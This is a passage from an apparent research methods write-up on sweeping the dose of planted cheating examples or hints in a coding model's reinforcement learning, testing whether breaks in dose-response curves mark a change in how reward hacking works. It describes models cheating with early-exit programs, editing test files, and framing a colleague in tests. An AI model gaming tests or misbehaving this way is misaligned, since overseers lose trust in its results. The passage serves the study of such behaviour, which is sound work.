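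As with other countermeasures, removal can eliminate a different share of misbehavior at each dose even if the mechanism stays the same. In the bell-curve example, lowering the average activity by 1 reduces misalignment from 50% to 16% in the model trained only on bad data, a cut of about two thirds. In the model trained on half bad data, it reduces misalignment from 2.3% to 0.13%, a cut of 94%. An unchanged mechanism would therefore produce a larger proportional effect at the lower dose in this example.

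The last step is difficult because the model cheats so rarely at the natural dose that even thousands of attempts would contain only a few cases for removal to prevent. The Qwen2.5-14B experiments suggest a more sensitive measure, in which the researcher gives the model a fixed bad response and a fixed good one and computes the probability the model assigns to each. If removing the high-dose direction lowers the probability of a particular early-exit program from 0.1% to 0.01%, the researcher can detect the change without sampling any attempts. The fixed programs should come from the original model's rare cases of cheating, because a test that uses programs from the high-dose model may only show that the direction matters for a kind of cheating the original model never attempts.

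## Choosing doses and seeds, and testing for a break

All three readouts vary between training runs, and many of the experiments so far trained only one to five models per condition. With so few models, a researcher often can't tell a break in the curve from random variation between runs. The smallest break an experiment can detect depends on which doses it uses, how many seeds each dose gets and how the researcher tests for a break.

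### Spacing the doses

The researcher first runs a pilot with a few runs at each of several widely spaced doses, say 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 30% planted cheating. The pilot shows where the coding model's readouts start to move, where they level off, and how much runs at the same dose differ.

The main doses should then rise by a constant factor. *Design and Development of Biological Assays*, from the medicine standards body United States Pharmacopeia (USP), covers tests that measure a drug's strength by its effect on animals or living cells. It describes doses that usually rise by a factor of 2, about 3, or 10. It recommends at least one more dose than the fitted curve has parameters, and preferably several more, with one or two doses supporting each flat end of the curve. A curve with four parameters therefore needs at least five doses, and seven or eight would be better.

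A logarithmic scale has no place for a dose of zero, which is the natural dose. One solution is to plot each dose at the cheating rate it produces after fine-tuning and before reinforcement learning. If the original model cheats 0.1% of the time and planting adds roughly its own fraction, then planting 0.1% doubles the initial rate, while planting 0.01% raises it only to 0.11%. Doses far below the natural rate are therefore almost copies of the natural dose. (The researcher has to count the natural rate directly, since importance sampling can badly underestimate it.)

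If the pilot or the main grid suggests a break between two doses, the next doses should fall in that interval and use new training runs, because the runs that suggested the break can't also confirm it.

All runs should get the same number of examples, weight updates and rollouts. Each seed should draw its own planted examples. The lowest doses may include only ten, and if every run used the same ten, their quirks would look like an effect of the dose.

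### A sham boost and fixed readouts

Planting examples also exposes the model to a particular writer, format and choice of problems. A sham boost, like a placebo, keeps all of these but removes the cheating. For the coding model, the same writer solves the same problems honestly, and these solutions replace the cheating ones.

A sham can have effects of its own. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* describes four models fine-tuned on examples in which keeping or sharing data, such as research data, was appropriate. Their rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2% on questions about user privacy, but stayed below 1% on the usual questions for emergent misalignment. The researcher should therefore take every readout on both the sham models and models with no planted data.

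The researcher should also settle the readouts before the main runs. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* warns that misalignment rates depend on the small set of questions used, the judge and the cutoff for calling an answer misaligned, and that a loss of capability can be mistaken for misalignment. A researcher who can adjust the questions, judge or cutoff afterward can probably find a break somewhere. Even if the readouts are settled in advance, testing three independent ones at the 5% level gives a 14% chance of at least one false alarm, so the researcher should name one as primary or use a stricter significance level for each.

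### Jumps that come from the metric

Some readouts jump because of how the researcher scores them. This became a well-known dispute in 2023, after researchers had reported "emergent abilities", skills that seemed to appear suddenly as language models grew. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring produced most of these jumps. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and an answer counts only when all L tokens are right, its accuracy is roughly

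p^L

A steady improvement in p then looks abrupt. Suppose an exploit has five steps and the coding model must get all of them right. As p, its success rate per step, rises from 50% to 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, its success rate on the whole exploit rises from 3% to 8%, 17%, 33% and 59%. With 20 attempts per model, the researcher would see no successes about half the time when p is 50%.

When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens, the jumps became smooth curves. Testing on more problems showed that the small models had been above chance all along. Over 92% of the hand-labeled emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under just two all-or-nothing metrics. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) reports the same contrast in trained models, where scores that required several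 correct fields jumped and scores for a single field rose gradually.

Later work found jumps that this explanation doesn't cover. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on two multiple-choice exams throughout pretraining. Once the pretraining loss fell below a certain value, accuracy improved sharply, and so did two continuous measures, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities).

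The onset step, the judge's cutoff and the success of a multistep exploit all involve thresholds, so the researcher should plot a continuous measure next to each, such as the judge's average score or the log-probability of a fixed cheating program. If only the thresholded measure jumps, the jump is weak evidence of a change in the model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends further checks with different prompts and different subsets of the test.

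### Runs that take off and runs that don't

Suppose five runs at one dose end with cheating rates of 90%, 90%, 90%, 2% and 2%. The mean is about 55%, but no run ended near that rate. A better summary is that three of five runs took off, though this gives only a very rough estimate of the probability of take-off, with a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 95%. With thirty take-offs in fifty runs, the interval would still be 45% to 74%.

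The table below gives invented probabilities of take-off, assuming that runs end at either 90% or 2%.

| Planted fraction | Probability of take-off | Mean cheating rate | Most common outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 11% | 2% |
| 2% | 30% | 28% | 2% |
| 4% | 50% | 46% | 2% or 90% |
| 8% | 70% | 64% | 90% |
| 16% | 90% | 81% | 90% |

The mean climbs smoothly although every run is all-or-nothing. A researcher with one run per dose would probably see a jump instead, at a dose determined by luck. Five runs per dose don't fully solve the problem, because there is a 59% chance that none of the five takes off at 1%, and the same chance that all of them do at 16%.

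In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained enough seeds to see this pattern clearly. One of their experiments was in effect a dose-response sweep. They randomly reinitialized the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, then continued training on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, using 80 models for each mixture. With 5% exam questions, most models scored near 0% because they failed to answer in the required format. With 10%, the models split into two clusters, one near 0% and one at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 models scored around 25% or higher.

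The split also appeared in the loss, a continuous measure, so it was not an artifact of scoring. Zhao and colleagues confirmed it with Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far the results are from the closest single-peaked distribution. In a separate addition experiment with 200 seeds per model size, the most common accuracy jumped at a certain size, while the share of successful runs and their average accuracy mostly changed gradually.

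Their experiment on grammar is closer to a change of mechanism. Small models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fit both the correct rule, based on sentence structure, and a shortcut based on word order. Other sentences in the training data favored one rule or the other, and the researchers varied the proportion of each. When 10% of these sentences favored the correct rule, some seeds scored 0% on a test that separates the rules, and others scored 80% to 100%. Even when all of them favored the correct rule, some models learned the shortcut. The dose changed the probability of each mechanism, and models trained at the same dose could have different mechanisms.

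These models were small or partly reset and were learning ordinary skills, so the clusters may not appear in reward hacking. But in the Qwen3-4B experiments with monitors, hacking was also suppressed in some runs and common in others, and Deng and colleagues found that onset differed widely between runs of the same recipe.

A researcher should plot every run separately and report two curves: the share of runs in which the behavior rises sharply, and the readout among those runs. Dip tests need many runs, so with five or ten per dose, looking at the plotted points is more useful.

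Sampling more rollouts from each trained model can't replace training with more seeds. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports reinforcement learning runs with three seeds for each of two training objectives. Every run showed a statistically significant effect against its own controls, but for one objective the effects across the three seeds were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. More rollouts would have measured each model's effect more precisely without showing the typical effect of the training recipe.

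The number of seeds needed depends on what is measured. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three runs of one recipe that averaged 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a set of tests. The models' logic scores ranged from 35.6 to 56.2, but all three always reasoned in Greek, as intended. The averages had a standard deviation of 4.4 points, from which the researchers calculated that detecting a 6.3-point difference would take about 11 seeds per condition, and detecting a 3.2-point difference about 40. That standard deviation is very uncertain because it comes from only three runs, and its 95% interval ran from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

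### Three candidate curves

To test for a break, the researcher compares a smooth curve with curves that contain one. The usual smooth curve is the Hill curve. For a dose d, the readout is

R(d) = L + (U − L) · d^h / (D^h + d^h)

L and U are the lower and upper plateaus, D is the dose halfway between them, and h sets the steepness. With x = log₁₀ d, the same curve is a logistic:

R = L + (U − L) / (1 + 10^(−h(x − log₁₀ D)))

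A Hill curve rises from 10% to 90% of the way between its plateaus over an 81-fold increase in dose if h is 1, a 3-fold increase if h is 4, and a 1.7-fold increase if h is 8. If the doses are a factor of 3 apart, a curve with h = 8 can look like a jump.

A segmented regression joins two straight lines at a break point ψ:

R = a + b·x + c·max(0, x − ψ)

The slope is b below the break and b + c above it. A step has a sudden change of size δ instead:

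R = a + δ·I(x > ψ)

where I is 1 above the break and 0 elsewhere.

A test for a break has to compare the data with the curve that an unchanged mechanism would produce. If that curve is a Hill curve and the researcher tests against a straight line, they will find a false break wherever the curve bends, given enough data. They can instead add a break to the Hill curve and check whether the fit improves. They can also compare models at a matched cheating rate, for example when each run first cheats in 30% of its attempts. With matched rates, the expected curve is flat apart from drift, which the controls can measure, so the researcher doesn't have to guess its shape.

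### Why an ordinary test finds too many breaks

If the researcher names the break point in advance, an ordinary t-test can compare the runs below it with those above it. Usually, though, the researcher tries every possible position and reports the one with the strongest evidence of a break. With ten independent positions and no real break, at least one would be significant at the 5% level about 40% of the time. Neighboring positions share most of their data, so the actual false-positive rate is lower, but still well above 5%.

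Piepho and Ogutu (2003) explain in *Inference for the break point in segmented regression* that standard likelihood theory doesn't apply to such tests, because the break point doesn't exist if there is no break. The estimate of ψ then has no true value to approach.

For thirty observations and a known break point, a t-statistic above 2.05 is significant at the 5% level. If the researcher has searched all positions for the break, the threshold rises to 3.19, according to the tables in *Testing for a General Changepoint in Medical and Psychometric Studies* (D'Angelo, 2025).

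The Davies test makes such a correction for a change in slope. As R Documentation's *Testing for a change in the slope* describes it, the procedure calculates an ordinary test statistic at each of several possible break points, ten by default, and adjusts the smallest p-value for the search. For a one-sided test with a large sample, Davies's upper bound is approximately

p ≤ Φ(−M) + V · exp(−M²/2) / √(8π)

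Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, M is the largest statistic, and V is the total absolute change in the statistic from each position to the next. For M = 2.3, the uncorrected p-value is 0.011. If V is 4, the corrected value is 0.067, which is no longer significant. The correction grows with V because a statistic that varies more between positions is more likely to be large at one of them by chance.

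D'Angelo uses a different statistic, which averages over the possible break points instead of picking the best. In simulations with a break in the middle of the data, it detected a jump of one standard deviation 56% of the time with 30 observations and 81% of the time with 50. It detected a jump half that size only 28% of the time with 50 observations. D'Angelo shows that power to detect a change in slope falls as the break moves toward either end of the range. This is a problem here because the researcher cares most about the stretch just above the natural dose, which is near one end.

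A bootstrap can test for a break with any smooth curve. The researcher fits the curve without a break and uses it to generate artificial experiments with the same doses, seeds and variation between runs. The researcher then finds the best break in each one. The p-value is the share of experiments, counting the real one, in which the best break is at least as strong as in the real data. The artificial data must include random variation between whole runs, not just between rollouts, because rollouts from one model are not independent evidence about the dose.

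The number of bootstrap samples limits how small the p-value can be. *Relationship Between Intelligence and Creative Potential* reports a break in the relation between two test scores with a p-value of 0.010, the smallest that its 99 bootstrap samples could give. The usual measure of fit, penalized for extra parameters, was better with the break by only about 2 points out of 33,600, so the evidence for the break is rather weak despite the p-value.

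Training models at new doses provides a test that depends less on statistical theory. Suppose models misbehave on 6% of unrelated tasks with 3% planted examples and on 20% with 10% planted examples. At a dose of 5.5%, halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale, a gradual curve might predict 13% misbehavior, while a step predicts either 6% or 20%. The researcher writes down both predictions, then trains new models at that dose. An average of 13% would not be enough to confirm the gradual curve, because half of the runs could be at 6% and half at 20%.

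### Comparing hints with planted examples

Bioassays offer a way to compare two kinds of boost. If one preparation of a drug is a diluted version of another, it needs a fixed multiple of the dose to produce the same response. On a logarithmic dose axis, its curve is the other curve shifted sideways, as in Schild analysis. Pharmacologists call such curves parallel, and the size of the shift gives the relative potency.

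*Implementation of Parallelism Testing for Four-Parameter Logistic Model in Bioassays* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2012) reports that diluted samples of a drug met the criteria for parallelism in 11 of 12 tests. Samples mixed with an inactive variant that competes with the drug failed 10 of 12, mostly because their curves leveled off too low.

Hints have no natural unit of dose, so the researcher can keep the wording fixed and use the share of training prompts that contain the hint. Suppose the untrained coding model cheats in 25% of attempts with the hint. Putting the hint in 20% of prompts then produces an initial cheating rate of about 5%, the same as planting 5% if the model reproduces the planted fraction. The hint curve should therefore lie a factor of 4 to the right of the planting curve.

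If the two boosts differ only in strength, all readouts should give the same factor. Suppose hints need four times the dose to produce the same cheating rate but sixteen times the dose to produce the same misbehavior on unrelated tasks. Then models that cheat equally often misbehave by different amounts on unrelated tasks, so the boosts differ in more than strength. The researcher should take these readouts without the hint in the prompt.

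To show that curves are parallel, Yang and colleagues recommend an equivalence test. The researcher sets limits in advance for the ratios between the curves' plateaus and slopes, for example 0.8 to 1.25, and accepts the curves as parallel only if the 90% confidence intervals for all the ratios fall within those limits. An ordinary test for a difference is less suitable because almost any two curves can pass it when the data are noisy, and curves that differ trivially may fail it when the data are very precise.

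Repeated tests of the same material can help set the limits. *The First WHO International Standard for Adalimumab*, a paper on an antibody drug, compared hidden duplicates of one sample and used the 95th percentile of the differences as its limit, which allowed slopes to differ by a factor of up to 1.38. For the coding model, the same planting sweep can be run twice with different seeds. This protects against rejecting curves that match, but if the runs vary a lot, the limits become so wide that quite different curves also pass.

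USP treats parallel curves as necessary but not sufficient for two samples to contain the same active substance, because different substances can produce similar curves. In training, parallel curves are not even necessary, because a hint can appear in at most 100% of prompts and its effect may level off for reasons unrelated to why the model cheats. If the curves are not parallel, the researcher should compare the models at matched cheating rates before concluding that the mechanisms differ.

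### A worked plan

Suppose the researcher wants to know whether the coding model's misbehavior on unrelated tasks changes abruptly with the planted fraction. The main measurement is the rate of that misbehavior when a run first cheats in 30% of its attempts. Runs that never reach 30% don't produce this measurement, so low doses, where such runs are more likely, need more seeds.

The researcher first runs a pilot with four seeds at each of five doses to roughly estimate how many runs will take off, then aims for about eight such runs at each dose.

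| Planted examples out of 10,000 | Expected share of runs that take off | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 32 |
| 10 (0.1%) | 40% | 20 |
| 30 (0.3%) | 60% | 14 |
| 100 (1%) | 80% | 10 |
| 300 (3%) | 100% | 8 |
| 1,000 (10%) | 100% | 8 |
| 3,000 (30%) | 100% | 8 |

That makes 100 runs, of which about 56 should take off. Another 16 runs use a sham boost at the highest dose, and 14 more, two per dose, close the loophole to measure drift. The researcher keeps 30 in reserve for two new doses in whichever gap between doses looks most like a break. With the 20 pilot runs, the total is 180. Deng and colleagues used about 9,000 GPU-hours for their 325 runs on models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. At the same average per run, this plan would take about 5,000 GPU-hours.

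The seven doses leave six places for a step. Dividing the 5% significance level by six is a simple and slightly conservative correction for the search, and raises the threshold for the t-statistic to about 2.74. For 80% power, the true step must be about 3.6 times its standard error, which is

σ·√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs below and above the break. For a break between 0.3% and 1%, with 24 runs below and 32 above, the smallest detectable step is 0.97σ. For a break just above the natural dose, with 8 runs below and 48 above, it is 1.37σ.

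If σ is 4 percentage points, the plan can detect a step of 3.9 points in the middle and 5.5 points just above the natural dose. It would easily detect a change from 6% to 15%. Testing each model on 1,000 tasks adds a sampling error of only about 1 point, so further tests of the same models would hardly help. But some readouts vary much more between seeds. The two seeds of Olmo 7B framed a colleague in 65% and 39% of tests, which implies a σ of about 18 points, though two runs are too few for a good estimate. At that σ, the smallest detectable steps would be about 18 points in the middle and 25 points just above the natural dose.

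These figures assume that the readout is flat apart from the step. If the readout may also change linearly with the logarithm of the dose, the smallest detectable step in the middle of the dose range doubles to 7.7 points, because a slope and a step are hard to tell apart with seven doses.

The plan is poor at detecting a break in the probability of take-off. With 20 runs at 0.1% and 14 at 0.3%, that probability would have to change by about 60 percentage points between the two doses for the researcher to detect the difference reliably. Three quarters of the runs at the natural dose never take off, so the ones that do may be unusual. For the runs that never take off, the researcher can still compare the probability that each model assigns to a fixed cheating program.

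## Whether a break in the curve shows a change of mechanism

Suppose the sweep on the coding model finds a break too large to be noise. To judge whether the mechanism changed there, a researcher needs to know how often breaks coincide with changes of mechanism. Large language models provide little evidence on this because researchers can't yet inspect the whole computation. Researchers can inspect it in some small networks and check whether the visible curve broke where the mechanism changed.

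### Two ways to add on a clock face

Modular addition wraps around, as on a clock, where 10 o'clock plus 5 hours is 3 o'clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to add numbers modulo 59. The networks usually learned to place the numbers around several circles, in a different order on each. Some networks then added the two numbers' angles, like adding hours on a clock. Others averaged the two numbers' points and found the answer from where the midpoint lay inside the circle, which the researchers compare to picking a slice of pizza.

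For inputs a and b, the algorithms give a candidate answer c these scores:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w is the angle between consecutive numbers. The pizza score also depends on how far apart the inputs are. On a 12-hour clock face, where w is 30°, the correct answer to 2 + 3 has a pizza score of 0.97. For 2 + 8, the midpoint between the inputs is the center of the circle, so every answer scores 0. Pizza networks compensate for this by combining several circles.

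The dose in this experiment was the attention rate, which is the strength of a transformer's ability to adjust how much each input contributes. The researchers varied it from 0 (fixed contributions) to 1 (ordinary attention). As the rate rose, the networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock. One internal measurement was the similarity between the output's responses to small changes in each of the two inputs, which was 99% in a typical pizza network and 33% in a typical clock network.

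Accuracy did not reveal the switch. The researchers plotted only networks that answered every held-out problem correctly, so the plots can't show whether accuracy ever dipped, but they do show that either algorithm can reach perfect accuracy. In a stress test that kept only the three main circles, the pizza network's accuracy fell to 91.4%, while the clock network's stayed at 100%.

Later work disputes that these are different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that both kinds of network narrow down the answer in the same abstract way, despite low-level differences. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) found nearly the same disc-shaped pattern in the first layer of neurons in the original clock and pizza models. Across hundreds of newly trained networks,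 neither of the original measurements always separated the two types, although the two types still differed on average.

The disagreement is partly about how detailed a description of the mechanism should be. The stress test matters more than the name of the algorithm to a researcher who wants to transfer a countermeasure from one model to another. If removing part of the network harms only one of the models, an intervention tested on one may fail on the other.

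### A smooth curve with two regimes

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) studied transformers that predict a number from up to 16 examples in the prompt. A linear rule generated the examples, and the network had to work out the rule without changing its weights. In training, the rules came from a fixed list, and the length of the list was the dose.

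A network can do well in training by memorizing the list. The best such strategy averages the memorized rules, giving rule i a weight proportional to

exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²)

where Eᵢ is the rule's total squared error on the examples and σ² is the variance of the noise. With the researchers' σ² of 0.25, a rule whose squared error is larger by 1 gets only 14% as much weight. This strategy fails on rules outside the list. Ridge regression, which fits a new rule to the examples, also works on those.

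With up to about 64 rules, the networks performed like the memorizing strategy. With longer lists, their performance moved smoothly toward ridge regression, so the curve had no obvious break. The researchers then increased the number of training examples per rule. This made the networks less like ridge regression when the list was somewhat below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 rules, and more like it when the list was above the threshold. Varying only the number of rules would have missed this threshold, because networks on either side of it differed in how they responded to further training.

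A researcher could look for the same pattern in the coding model by training longer at every dose. If misbehavior on unrelated tasks then falls at low doses and rises at high ones, there may be two regimes even if the original curve was smooth. A network on one side of the threshold may still contain more than one strategy, though. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, predicted networks' outputs almost perfectly by treating them as a weighted average of memorizing and generalizing strategies. The weights shifted with the number of tasks and the length of training. Their account describes only behavior, so it doesn't show that each strategy has its own circuit (a group of connected parts that carries out one computation).

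In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) traced the circuits in networks that predicted the next state in a sequence from one of K random processes. A network could memorize each process's probabilities and recall them after identifying the process, or it could generalize by estimating the probabilities from the sequence itself. As K increased, the networks switched sharply from memorizing to generalizing at about K = 94. Near that value, networks trained from 64 different seeds varied. Some formed the generalizing circuit quickly, and others had not formed it after 50,000 training steps.

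This break did separate two mechanisms, but its position depended on how fast each one developed. Slowing the growth of the generalizing circuit roughly doubled the threshold, and helping the network memorize raised it about tenfold. At values of K somewhat above the threshold, networks learned to generalize without memorizing first, but gradually switched to memorizing if training continued. Memorizing networks also changed circuits gradually, first identifying the process from how often each state occurred and later relying on pairs of neighboring states.

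### A break that comes late

In grokking, a network memorizes its training examples and then, after a long delay, suddenly starts answering new problems correctly. Nanda, Chan and colleagues traced this in a transformer that learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the possible pairs (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). The variable was training time instead of dose.

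The fully trained network used five frequencies, each corresponding to one way to arrange the numbers around a circle. The researchers measured the error at earlier checkpoints twice, once with only these frequencies in the output and once without them. If the new circuit is growing, the error with only the five frequencies should fall, and the error on the training problems without them should rise.

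Both changes began at about epoch 1,400 and continued for 8,000 epochs, while the ordinary error on new problems stayed high. That error dropped suddenly only after epoch 9,400, as the network lost what remained of its memorized solution. The mechanism did change, but the new circuit began to form long before the visible break. Similarly, models just below a break in a dose-response curve might already contain much of the mechanism that produces the behavior above it.

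Different internal measurements can also place the change at different times. According to *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), the last layer of networks learning modular addition typically becomes organized before the representation of the inputs settles. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that researchers usually derive progress measures from the finished mechanism and apply them to earlier checkpoints. A researcher who doesn't know what the high-dose coding model computes can't build such a measure.

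### Poisoning by a familiar drug

Toxicologists have faced the same problem for longer. They often test animals at high doses to learn about low ones, and the way a substance causes harm can change with the dose. They call such a change a dose-dependent transition. Slikker and colleagues discussed these transitions in a 2004 paper.

Acetaminophen (paracetamol) is a good example. At ordinary doses, the liver makes most of the drug harmless by attaching sulfate or a sugar acid to it. *N-Acetyl Cysteine Overdose Inducing Hepatic Steatosis and Systemic Inflammation* reports that about 5% to 10% becomes a toxic compound called NAPQI, which the liver neutralizes with glutathione. *Evidence-based selection of training compounds for use in the mechanism-based integrated prediction* describes how, at high doses, the sulfate and sugar acid pathways run short of the substances they need, so a larger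 share of the drug becomes NAPQI. Once the glutathione runs out, NAPQI binds to proteins and liver cells die.

Suppose, in arbitrary units, that 10% of every dose becomes NAPQI and the liver can neutralize 1 unit of it. Doses of 5 and 10 leave no NAPQI behind, while a dose of 20 leaves 1 unit and a dose of 40 leaves 3. The harm starts abruptly above a dose of 10, although the same reaction produces NAPQI at every dose. Doubling the glutathione would move the break to 20. The standard antidote works mainly by supplying raw material for glutathione.

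Whether the mechanism changes at the break depends on what is being explained. The toxic compound comes from the same source on both sides of the break, but the process that kills liver cells hardly operates at ordinary doses. The coding model could have a similar break if some habit, such as checking its own work, prevents most cheating until the boost becomes too strong. Strengthening that habit should then move the break to a higher dose.

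Some reported differences in mechanism are artifacts of the experiments. In *The multiple mechanisms and modes of cell death after acetaminophen overdose*, Jaeschke and Ramachandran (2025) attribute many contradictory findings to flawed methods and misread data. But they also accept that the dose, the solvent and other conditions can really change how the cells die.

### What engineers check before they extrapolate

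Engineers also boost rare failures in accelerated life testing, where they run a component at high temperature or voltage for a few weeks to learn how it will fail over ten years. The method works only if the stress makes the same failures happen sooner.

A common check uses the Weibull distribution, in which the fraction of components that have failed by time t is

F(t) = 1 − exp(−(t/η)^β)

The scale η is the time by which 63% of components have failed. The shape β is below 1 if the risk of failure falls with age, 1 if it stays constant and above 1 if it rises as components wear out. If stress only speeds up the same process, η should shrink while β stays the same. The course notes *Accelerated Life Testing* define the acceleration factor as the life in normal use divided by the life under stress. On a logarithmic time axis, a constant factor shifts the whole curve sideways, like the parallel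 curves in a bioassay.

The extrapolation depends heavily on the shape, β. Suppose η is 1,000 hours under stress and the acceleration factor is 10, so η is 10,000 hours in normal use. With β = 2, 1% of components fail in their first 1,000 hours of normal use, but 9.5% would fail if β were really 1 under those conditions.

ReliaSoft's *Accelerated Life Testing Data Analysis Reference* recommends a likelihood ratio test for a common shape. The engineer fits the data once with a separate shape at each stress level and once with a single shape, then calculates

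T = 2(Σ ln Lⱼ − ln L₀)

where Lⱼ is the likelihood of the separate fit at level j and L₀ is that of the fit with a common shape. With three stress levels, a T above 5.99 is evidence against a common shape at the 5% level.

The test has limits that apply equally to boosted models. Different kinds of failure can have the same shape. The shape may also vary with stress for reasons other than a new kind of failure, and some statistical models allow for this, including those in Wang, Niu and He's *Accelerated Lifetime Data Analysis with a Nonconstant Shape Parameter* and *Likelihood-Based Regression for Weibull Accelerated Life Testing Model Under Censored Data* (2026). Few components fail under normal stress, so the engineer can't easily check the shape at the level that matters most.

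The shape fitted to onset times in the coding model can change even when the mechanism doesn't, so the test can mislead there. In the earlier replicator example, raising the initial rate from 1% to 10% moved onset from about step 46 to step 22. The shape stays constant if seeds differ only in s, because all onset times then shrink by the same factor. But if seeds differ only in the log-odds of the initial rate, the boost subtracts the same number of steps from each onset time. A spread of 10 steps then stays at 10 while the mean roughly halves. The fitted shape falls from about 5.3 to 2.3, which would lead an engineer to suspect a new kind of failure even though every run follows the same rule.

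### Breaks without a new mechanism

A single mechanism can produce a break in at least six ways:

- Reinforcement learning magnifies a small difference in the initial rate, especially when many batches contain no example of the behavior.
- The reward starts to favor the behavior at some dose, as when models began to follow suggestions that were right more often than a guess.
- A hidden quantity rises gradually until the behavior appears, as OpenAI's toxic persona feature may have done.
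- The score has a cutoff, or a few seeds happen to take off at one dose and not at the next.
- The boost disrupts the model in general, as a large entropy bonus does when it makes the text incoherent.
- A defense runs out, as glutathione does after an overdose.

The rise and fall of German answers in Clarke and colleagues' experiments does not belong on this list. One learning rule may explain the curve, but the finished models had learned different associations, so their mechanisms differed.

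### New mechanisms without a break

The opposite error is to miss a change of mechanism because the curve is smooth. This can happen when two mechanisms produce the same visible result. The two Olmo models trained with and without a KL penalty hacked at similar rates, but only one wrote openly about the hack. In Countdown-Code, a hacking rate includes both edits to the test file and changes to the target number, without distinguishing them.

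The mix of two strategies can also shift gradually. Suppose the coding model's original way of cheating goes with misbehavior on 2% of unrelated tasks, and a new way goes with misbehavior on 20%. At a planted fraction d, let the new way account for d/(d + 4%) of the model's behavior. Its share is 20% at a dose of 1%, 50% at 4% and 80% at 16%, and the average misbehavior rises from 5.6% to 11% and then 16.4%. The whole curve is

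2% + 18% · d/(d + 4%)

This is exactly a Hill curve with a steepness of 1. A researcher who tested it for a break would correctly find none, yet a different mechanism would cause most of the behavior at the highest of these doses.

Averaging over seeds can also smooth out abrupt changes. The mechanism may also switch below the lowest boosted dose, where the change is hard to see because natural cheating is rare.

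Training loss is a particularly poor place to look for a break. *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (2022) proves for a class of simplified networks of finite depth that the lowest achievable training loss can't jump as a setting varies. The solution that achieves it can still change abruptly. If the losses of two solutions trace crossing lines as the setting varies, a network trained to the minimum follows the lower line. At the crossing, the network switches from one solution to the other, and its loss bends without jumping.

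### How much a break should change one's mind

Bayes' rule shows how strong the evidence is. Suppose the researcher starts with a probability of 0.3 that boosting shifted the mechanism. Suppose also that a given readout breaks in 70% of sweeps with a shift and in 40% of those without one. All of these numbers are invented, since nobody has measured how often breaks accompany shifts in language models. After a break, the probability of a shift is

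0.3 × 0.7 / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.43

So even after seeing the break, the researcher should think a shift in mechanism is slightly less likely than not. Without a break, the probability of a shift falls only to 0.18.

Breaks in several readouts at the same dose could be much stronger evidence. If they occur in 40% of sweeps with a shift and 5% of sweeps without one, the probability of a shift rises to 0.77. The next table repeats the calculation for other starting probabilities.

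| Probability before the sweep | No break in one readout | Break in one readout | Breaks in several readouts at one dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.92 |

The 5% figure assumes that the readouts seldom break together without a shift in mechanism. If three readouts were independent, all three would break in 6.4% of sweeps without a shift (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4), and they would break at the same dose even less often. But the readouts usually share a cause. When the cheating rate jumps, misbehavior elsewhere, the response to a countermeasure and the average activity of a feature may all jump with it. If this happens in 30% of sweeps without a shift, the additional readouts provide little independent evidence, and breaks in several of them raise the probability only to 0.36, less than a single break did in the original calculation.

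Comparing models at the same cheating rate removes this common cause, though others can remain, such as a general loss of capability. Researchers could estimate the real frequencies by running sweeps in which they know whether the mechanism changed. In some sweeps, they would switch to planting a different kind of hack at a chosen dose, and in the rest they would change only how often a single kind appears. The share of sweeps with a break in each group would replace the invented percentages, at least for that model and task.

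### Tests that separate the explanations

A matched-rate comparison is a natural first check because it can use checkpoints the researcher has already saved. Suppose a gap at matched rates appears in 80% of sweeps with a shift in mechanism and 15% of those without. After a single break, finding a gap would raise the probability of a shift from 0.43 to 0.80, while finding none would lower it to 0.15. These probabilities assume that the gap provides evidence beyond the break itself, which is reasonable only if the researcher did not already match the rates when looking for the break.

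If the break comes from a scarcity of examples, drawing more rollouts per batch should move it to lower doses. But a break that moves can still mark a change of mechanism. When Gibson and colleagues changed how fast the circuits developed, the threshold moved by a factor of two to ten, and the networks on either side still used different circuits. Moving the break shows what determines its position, but the researcher still has to compare the models on each side to find out whether the mechanism changed.

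Another test is to lower the dose again. A system shows hysteresis if its state at a given dose depends on whether the dose has been rising or falling. *Hysteresis, neural avalanches and critical behaviour near a first-order transition* (2019) describes this test in a simulated network of spiking neurons, where the researchers strengthened the connections for 50 seconds and then weakened them for 50. Hysteresis suggests that the system has two stable states with a barrier between them. *Cascade of phase transitions in the training of Energy-based models* (2024) explains that a system can stay in its old state for a while after the other state becomes favorable, which delays the switch in both directions.

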